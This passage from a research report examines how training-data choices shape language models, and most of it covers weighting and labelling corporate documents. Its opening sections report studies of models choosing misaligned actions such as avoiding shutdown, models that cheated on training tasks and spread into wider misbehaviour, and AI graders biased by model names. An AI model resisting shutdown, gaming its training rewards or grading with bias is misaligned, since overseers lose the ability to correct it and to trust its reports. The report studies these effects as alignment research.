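| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. The improvement also spread to situations the documents had not covered, but the effect of the bad examples did not.

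Post-training weakened these differences without removing them. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text scored 34 percent and the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored 9 percent. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI scored lower than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad conduct early in training may make such conduct easier to correct in post-training. Adding these documents only late in training did cause a lasting increase in the score.

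Good examples also worked when added late. A model trained on them only in the final stage before post-training, about 1 percent of its training to that point, chose the bad action 15 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13 percent for the model trained on them throughout. The good examples slightly lowered average scores on seven ability tests, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The 45 percent for ordinary web text is close to what chance would produce. Each question had two options, which the team presented in both orders, so a model that chose at random would score 50 percent. The ordinary model may have had little preference either way. The experiment shows clearly that good examples can teach a strong preference for good conduct, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary web text makes models behave badly. The lower score after filtering suggests that text about AI has some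 effect.

The test also closely resembled the training. The team wrote about 2,800 good documents for each situation they covered, and the situations they didn't cover used the same two-option format. Choosing between two written answers is easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools. The models were small, and their post-training did not include the reasoning training that developers of leading models now use.

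Later work has had mixed results. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Korbak and colleagues found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear during reasoning training, and that the documents did not clearly improve behaviour in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but these were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure. Both findings cast doubt on whether the improvement Tice and colleagues measured would persist in a commercial model.

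Other experiments suggest that the content of the documents matters a great deal. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. Documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad character stopped the wider misbehaviour. But Tice and colleagues tested whether their own documents could prevent a similar spread of bad behaviour and found no benefit.

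### Good conduct and accurate beliefs

These results suggest that favourable text about AI might improve a model's conduct but also give it an inflated view of AI. If developers remove company documents to make the model's beliefs more accurate, a larger share of the remaining text will describe AI failing or causing harm.

Suppose 100 documents each describe an AI system in use. Companies wrote 40 of them, and 36 of those report success. Journalists and users wrote the other 60, and only 24 of those report success, because failures are more newsworthy. The share of documents reporting success is 60 percent, and removing the company documents lowers it to 40 percent. If the systems actually succeed half the time, the removal replaces a 10-point overestimate with a 10-point underestimate.

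Removing company documents may do little harm to a model's behavior, though. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the documents that improved behavior showed an AI facing a serious temptation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down, and often explained why it chose not to give in. These documents weren't company publicity, and a press release about a faster customer service bot wouldn't describe such a choice. The team's filter also presumably removed company announcements along with other documents about AI, and the filtered model behaved better than the unfiltered one.

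A larger share of reports about AI failing also isn't the same as more stories about AI scheming. A news article about a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy describes an error, whereas Tice and colleagues tested deliberate misconduct. Even adding millions of documents about misconduct throughout training raised the score by only six percentage points and had no effect on situations the documents did not cover.

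Describing how an AI should behave is different from claiming how well it performs. "The assistant tells the user when a test fails" can be a rule, and a rule doesn't become false because some assistants break it. "Our assistant resolves 80 percent of complaints" is a factual claim, and a model trained on it may learn something false. A developer can therefore give performance claims less weight and still add separate documents about intended conduct. Those documents can also encourage accuracy, for example by describing an AI that admits its mistakes and questions its maker's figures.

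This reply works less well for the documents that Tice and colleagues used. Some were written as news articles or research papers about AI systems that had supposedly behaved well. If a model treats these as reports of real events, it could come to believe that AI systems can nearly always be trusted. Documents written openly as rules or fiction would make that less likely, but they might also influence the model's behavior less.

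An inflated view of other AI systems could be a safety problem because developers use models to check other models' work. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to answers labelled with the names of more capable models. An agent with this bias may miss errors it is supposed to find.

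Researchers could test whether the conflict is real using the models that Tice and colleagues have released. Nobody seems to have asked these models factual questions about how often AI systems fail, deceive their users or ignore instructions. If the best-behaved model also gave the most optimistic answers, the documents that improved its behaviour would have made its beliefs less accurate. If it answered as accurately as the model trained on ordinary text, developers could improve a model's behaviour without misleading it about AI.

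## Ways of weighting corporate documents, and what has been tested

A developer that knows which documents come from companies can leave them out, use them less often, label them, rewrite them or pair them with independent evidence. Researchers have tried several of these methods in training, but mostly measured the results with general benchmarks, such as school science questions, which don't test whether a model repeats a vendor's figure as fact.

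### Leaving text out or using less of it

The cheapest option is to give corporate text a sampling weight below 1. The model then sees the same documents, only less often. Suppose 10 billion tokens in a pool of 100 billion are corporate and everything else has a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.5, corporate text makes up

$$\frac{0.5\times 10}{0.5\times 10+90}=5.3\%$$

of the mix.

Down-weighting corporate documents has much less effect on subjects where companies wrote most of the text. If a vendor and its partners wrote 90 of the 100 documents about a database product, their documents would need a weight of about 0.11 to bring their share down to half. If they wrote all 100, their share stays the same at any weight above zero, and a lower weight only makes the model learn less about the product.

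Myntti and colleagues provide the best evidence on how useful commercial text is. They trained a separate model on each main register in the HPLT v2 corpus. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens, then tested on nine sets of questions covering general knowledge, science and common sense. The three weakest models were those trained on advertisements and commercial sites, on machine translations, and on song lyrics and poems. All three did worse than random guessing on the harder of two sets of science exam questions.

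A model trained on the full, unsorted corpus beat every model trained on a single main register. A model trained only on documents that were both instructive and informational did better than the full-corpus model. The best mix added more instructions, descriptions and opinion pieces, and it also beat a sample of FineWeb. None of the mixes included commercial text, so the experiment shows that advertisements make poor training data by themselves, but not whether a mix with 5 percent commercial text is better or worse than one with none.

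The model trained only on news articles also scored among the worst. A developer that set weights from these averages would cut journalism along with advertising, even though journalists often check companies' claims. None of the nine tests covered whether a product works as its maker says.

Researchers could measure the marginal value of commercial text by training two models on the same data mix, but replacing 5% of the tokens with commercial text for one model. Both models would then answer questions about products that third parties have tested. Myntti and colleagues used about 11,000 hours of processor time per model, so two models would take about 22,000 hours.

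Some developers already train on less advertising. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes an open model for business use. Its developers sorted samples of web text by subject and found that most of it was advertisements, lifestyle news, and entertainment and sports news. They reduced the share of advertising and low-value news, and increased the share of fields such as finance, law, manufacturing and healthcare. The increase probably brought some corporate text back in, since companies write much of the web's text about manufacturing and finance.

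### The case against filtering

Filtering may matter less as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the tokens. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on raw text once they had trained long enough. The researchers project that, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens, raw text could give better results than text from a standard filter at around 10³⁰ operations, far more than any known training run has used.

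Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the training text, including documents with the words in random order. Large models still performed well and sometimes even improved. But a scrambled page looks different from ordinary prose, so a model can learn to treat it separately. They name one kind of text that could still do harm, "non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality data", and report that they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. A polished vendor study with an inflated figure fits that description fairly well. The experiment couldn't detect the harm from such a study because it mainly measured how well models predict other text, and a model that has learned a popular false claim will be very good at predicting pages that repeat it.

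Removing all corporate text would remove facts for which the company is usually the only original source, such as a product's memory limits, a cloud provider's account of its own outage, and the test results in a system card. Specifications and admissions of failure are also among the more reliable things companies publish.

A model trained without marketing would probably be worse at recognising it. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that models trained on some toxic text represent it better internally, and that this makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Whether the same is true of marketing is unknown. If it is, a small sample may be enough, since sales pages closely resemble one another.

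### Filtering by commercial bias

A developer can remove only the most promotional company documents instead of treating all company text alike. Idahl and colleagues built the PROPELLA-1 models, which rate commercial bias on a five-level scale, and have published labels for more than three billion documents in English and 14 other European languages. The labels cover parts of several large corpora, including FinePDFs and Nemotron-CC. A developer using these labeled documents can filter out "pure marketing" with one line of code.

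Labelling a new corpus takes more computing. The largest of the three models takes about 10.3 hours to label a million documents on one H100, a standard AI processor. At that rate, labelling the 9.8 billion web documents left after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates would take about 100,000 processor hours. That is a lot for a university, but a small part of what a leading developer uses for training.

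Idahl and colleagues suggest that marketing text may make a model less objective, but they had not trained a model to test this when they published the labels in February 2026, and no such test seems to have appeared since. The experiment would be fairly cheap to run because the labels already exist.

Because the filter selects by tone, it could be unfair to small firms. A start-up's enthusiastic founder may write its product page, while a large company's editors turn the same claim into a calm white paper. The filter would remove the start-up's page and keep the white paper, even if the start-up's figures were more accurate. Filtering by a site's reputation would have a similar effect, because a new firm has no reputation yet.

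### Labelling the source

Source labels let a developer keep a document and tell the model where it came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90 percent of training. The model could read the name but was not trained to predict it. The last 10 percent of training used text without the names, because a model trained only on labelled pages averaged 50.3 percent on ten tests when the labels were missing, compared with 55.7 percent for a model trained the ordinary way.

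With both stages, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 percent after 160 billion tokens, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The labels take almost no extra work to produce, because crawlers already record web addresses.

One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5 percent. This is weak evidence that labels make a model more truthful, because the ordinary model reached 37.8 percent when trained on more text, and each score comes from a single training run. With no more than 1,000 questions, the 3.3-point gap is also only about 1.5 times the standard error, if the two models' mistakes are independent. A model that avoids common falsehoods may also still repeat false claims from a vendor's survey.

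Gao and colleagues also replaced every domain name with a random string, and the average score was again 56.7 percent. Apparently the labels only had to show which pages came from the same place, without identifying it as, for example, Wikipedia. A developer might therefore be able to label publishers without rating them, and let the model learn what each publisher's documents are like from the rest of the corpus.

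The labels also changed how the model answered. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7 percent without a label, 60.9 percent with a trivia site's address before each question, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A model trained with publisher labels might similarly answer differently depending on whether the label names the vendor or an independent tester, but nobody seems to have tried this with companies.

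Later results are mixed. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. A model trained with full web addresses as labels matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens, but only when each test question came with five solved examples. Without examples, the two models averaged 46.9 and 46.7 percent. The two-stage method used by Gao and colleagues brought no improvement, possibly because the data and testing software were different. Labels for educational quality, topic and format did not speed up training either.

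Some of the same researchers then tested more detailed labels in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). They report that a quality score with at least ten times as many levels saved as much training text as full web addresses did. Detailed descriptions of topic and format saved about half as much, and broad categories still saved nothing. The single label "corporate" may therefore be too broad to speed up training. It could still affect which claims a model treats as true, but neither study measured that.

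*Beyond URLs* also describes placing labels after the text and training the model to predict them. A label in that position comes too late to help the model interpret the claims, but learning to predict "a software vendor paid for this study" from the study's text might make the model better at recognising such studies. It would be worth testing whether this teaches a model about marketing.

Web addresses are poor labels for white papers in cloud storage or press releases on Yahoo Finance. The publisher's name in the document is a better label, but developers would have to record it before cleaning software deletes it.

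### Whether labels change what a model believes

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested belief more directly. They gave famous people invented aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements about which alias belonged to whom. Each statement began with one of two random strings, one used only for true statements and the other only for false ones. A statement counted as true if questions and answers elsewhere in the data fitted the person it named.

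The model then trained on new statements with the same two strings, but without any matching questions and answers. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their statements had begun with the reliable string, so it had learned which string marked reliable statements from the accuracy of earlier ones alone. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and it was larger in bigger models. The experiments used only artificial data, and the paper describes a test on real training text as future work.

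In another version, the reliable string came with true statements only 95 percent of the time, and the unreliable string with false statements equally often. The model then absorbed false statements from the usually reliable source more than true ones from the usually unreliable source, even though it had seen questions and answers that showed which statements were true. Corporate text carries a similar risk because a company might publish thousands of accurate product manuals and a few inflated market forecasts, and a label with only the company's name could make the forecasts more believable. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) likewise describes a core limitation of giving each source a single rating, which is that a source's credibility depends on the claim. A better label would also give the type of document, so that the model could learn separately how reliable the company's manuals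 and forecasts are.

Explicit warnings can fail badly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, on invented documents about a false fact, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. They did this separately for 24 false facts, each time using 40,000 invented documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. In one version, every document began with a notice that it had been written to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also identified the false parts.

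The warnings weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as a different law of gravity, but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false, but it had still learned the claims. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, made no clear difference. Most inflated corporate claims are plausible, so a label such as "sponsored content" might do very little to weaken a model's belief in them.

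The two experiments may be consistent if models learn to discount a label mainly from how often statements carrying it are wrong, and much less from its wording. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the training data showed that statements with one string tended to be wrong. Slocum and colleagues attached warnings to thousands of documents that all supported the same claim, and the model had no examples of similar warnings turning out to be right. This explanation would also account for random strings working as well as real addresses for Gao and colleagues. It is a guess based on three quite different experiments. If it is right, labels on vendor studies will help only if the corpus also contains enough independent tests to show when the vendors were wrong.

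A model can also rely too much on a label. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) proposes that fact-checking agents should base their verdicts on the content of the evidence, and that reliability labels should affect only their confidence and whether they look for more evidence. The test is to swap the "high" and "low" labels while leaving the text and source names unchanged. The same test would work for corporate labels. If a model changes its answer when "vendor" and "university" are swapped on the same report, and doesn't look for more evidence first, it is basing its answer on the label.

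Labels that show a source's reputation may favour large firms. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* reports that models' belief changes correlated slightly more with a source's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), although both correlations were close to zero.

AI developers also have a conflict of interest in deciding what the labels say, because they publish corporate documents themselves. A developer could rate its own system cards as reliable and a competitor's as promotional, and few outsiders would know. Labels that state checkable facts, such as who published a document, who paid for it and when it appeared, are harder to bias than reliability scores. Publishing the labeling rules would also let outsiders check whether a developer treats its own documents like everyone else's.

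### Rewriting into neutral prose

Some developers have language models rewrite web pages before training. The rewritten text can leave out marketing slogans and calls to buy, but producing it takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues had a model write a topic of two or three words for each document, and this took about as much computing as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Rewriting whole documents would take far more.

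Rewriting can also add errors. *RePro* (2025) compares several rewriting methods on a web page with five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War. Some added material that was not on the page, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. A model trained with a reward for faithfulness kept the original content and removed the advertisements around it.

A faithful rewrite of a vendor's white paper has a different problem, because it keeps the claim but removes the signs of a sales pitch. For example, the brochure line "Our award-winning platform slashes costs by 40 percent!" might become "The platform reduces costs by 40 percent." The figure is no more accurate, but the reader has lost two good reasons to doubt it, the boast and the word "our".

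The new version may also carry more weight in training. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), a language model rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia. All three quality classifiers tested scored the rewritten pages higher than the originals, though the scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier changed least. A developer that rewrites marketing before filtering it could therefore repeat it more often in training. The commercial bias filter would also be less useful, since the rewrite would have removed most of what it detects.

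Wikipedia's neutrality rules require more than a calm tone. They tell editors not to state opinions or seriously contested assertions as facts, and *TSM-Bench* (2026) quotes them in a prompt for rewriting biased sentences. By that standard, a vendor's claim about savings should read, "The vendor reports that its platform reduces costs by 40 percent." This wording works like a source label placed just before the claim, and it would probably be much safer than changing the tone alone. Nobody seems to have trained models on both attributed and tone-only rewrites to see which figures they later repeat as facts.

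### Pairing claims with independent tests

Developers could also put a company's claim and an independent result into the same training document. One could give Epic's own figures for its sepsis model, followed by the lower figure from the outside test in Michigan. The language model would learn the two results together and who produced each.

Pairing claims in this way appears to be untested. The closest evidence, an experiment by Slocum and colleagues in which warnings identified the false parts of each document, isn't encouraging. But those documents still contained long arguments for the false claim, and the warnings didn't include a competing study. A short document that gives both results and explains why they differ might work better.

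The vendor's report and the outside test would have to form a single document. Gao and colleagues, for example, prevented their models from attending across document boundaries, even between adjacent documents in the same training sequence. Placing the test after the report as a separate document would have no special effect in such a system.

The main limitation of pairing is that independent researchers test few products, often years after the vendor's first claims. Developers would also need to check that both sources measured the same thing, because a badly matched pair could mislead the model about an accurate claim. Pairing is therefore most practical for widely repeated figures, such as the false claim that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks.

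### How editors and librarians do it

Wikipedia's rules let editors cite a company's own publications for facts about the company itself, such as when it opened an office. The claim must not be exceptional, unduly self-serving or about anyone else, and the article must not rest mainly on such sources. When deciding whether a company should have an article, editors look for substantial coverage by independent sources and don't count press releases.

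These rules depend on the claim as well as the source. A press release can support a product's launch date but not the claim that the product is better than a competitor's. This distinction fits the evidence about which corporate claims tend to be accurate, but a single sampling weight for the whole press release applies equally to both claims.

In 2010, the Australian librarian Jess Tyndall published AACODS, a checklist for assessing the authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance of grey literature. A reviewer applies it by reading one document at a time. Software can look for an author and a date. The labels by Idahl and colleagues include commercial bias, which covers part of objectivity, and how quickly a document becomes outdated. Accuracy is much harder to check automatically, because it often requires evidence from outside the document.

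Training data doesn't need rules as strict as Wikipedia's. Wikipedia presents its text to readers as fact, so its editors have to keep doubtful claims out or attribute them. A training corpus can include a doubtful claim as long as the model learns whose claim it is.

### A proposed policy

The weights in the following proposed policy are judgements based on the evidence about accuracy and the limits of each method, and nobody has tested them. Each weight is the average number of times the model sees a document of that type.

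| Type of document | Weight | What the label states |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals, specifications, incident reports and system cards | 1 | Publisher, date and product version |
| White papers that mainly explain a technology | 1 | Publisher, date and what the publisher sells |
| Vendor surveys and commissioned studies | 0.5 | Publisher, date and who paid |
| Press releases | 0.5 for all versions of an announcement together | Issuer and date |
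| Sales pages | 0.1 | Publisher |
| Reports with invented references | 0 | Not applicable |

Developers should apply these weights after any upsampling for quality. The best pages in Olmo 3's example curve appear seven times. If a commissioned study scored that well and a developer halved its weight, the model would still train on it 3.5 times on average. A firm limit on repetition may therefore matter more than the discount.

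Suppose again that a pool of 100 billion tokens contains 10 billion corporate ones. Of these, 2 billion are manuals and similar documents, 3 billion are white papers, 1 billion are surveys and studies, 1 billion are press releases and 3 billion are sales pages. If no announcement appears in more than one version, the policy keeps 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 6.3 billion tokens, or 6.5 percent of the new mix. That is more than the 5.3 percent left by halving all corporate text. But sales pages make up 0.3 percent of the mix instead of 1.6 percent, and manuals and similar documents 2.1 percent instead of 1.1 percent.

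One document can contain both reliable and unreliable claims, so the policy also needs rules for claims.

| Type of claim | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Price, file format or technical limit | Keep as stated, with the date and version |
| Admission of a fault or failure | Keep as stated, with the date |
| Comparison with a competitor | Attribute to the vendor and add an independent test if there is one |
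| Percentage from a survey | Attribute, and keep the sample and the question |
| Market size or total loss | Attribute, and add other estimates |
| Financial return | Attribute, name who paid and keep the assumptions |
| Forecast | Attribute and date, and add the outcome once it is known |

Applying these rules to every sentence in a corpus would cost too much. A developer could start with the few thousand corporate statistics that appear in the most documents, since a model is most likely to learn these. Software can find candidates by searching for the same figure near the same words, which would also catch many of the rewrites that deduplication misses.

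The rules should be the same for firms of every size, so a small firm's manual should get the same weight as Microsoft's, even if it names no author or comes from a plain website. The model's developer should give its own announcements the same weights and labels as its competitors'.

The weight for vendor surveys and commissioned studies is the least certain, because it depends on how well the labels work. If tests showed that a model trained on labelled studies reliably connects each figure with the vendor that paid for it, the weight could rise to 1, because the model would gain information without learning the figure as established fact. If the labels had as little effect as the warnings Slocum and colleagues tested, 0.5 would probably be too high for any study whose claims nobody else has checked.
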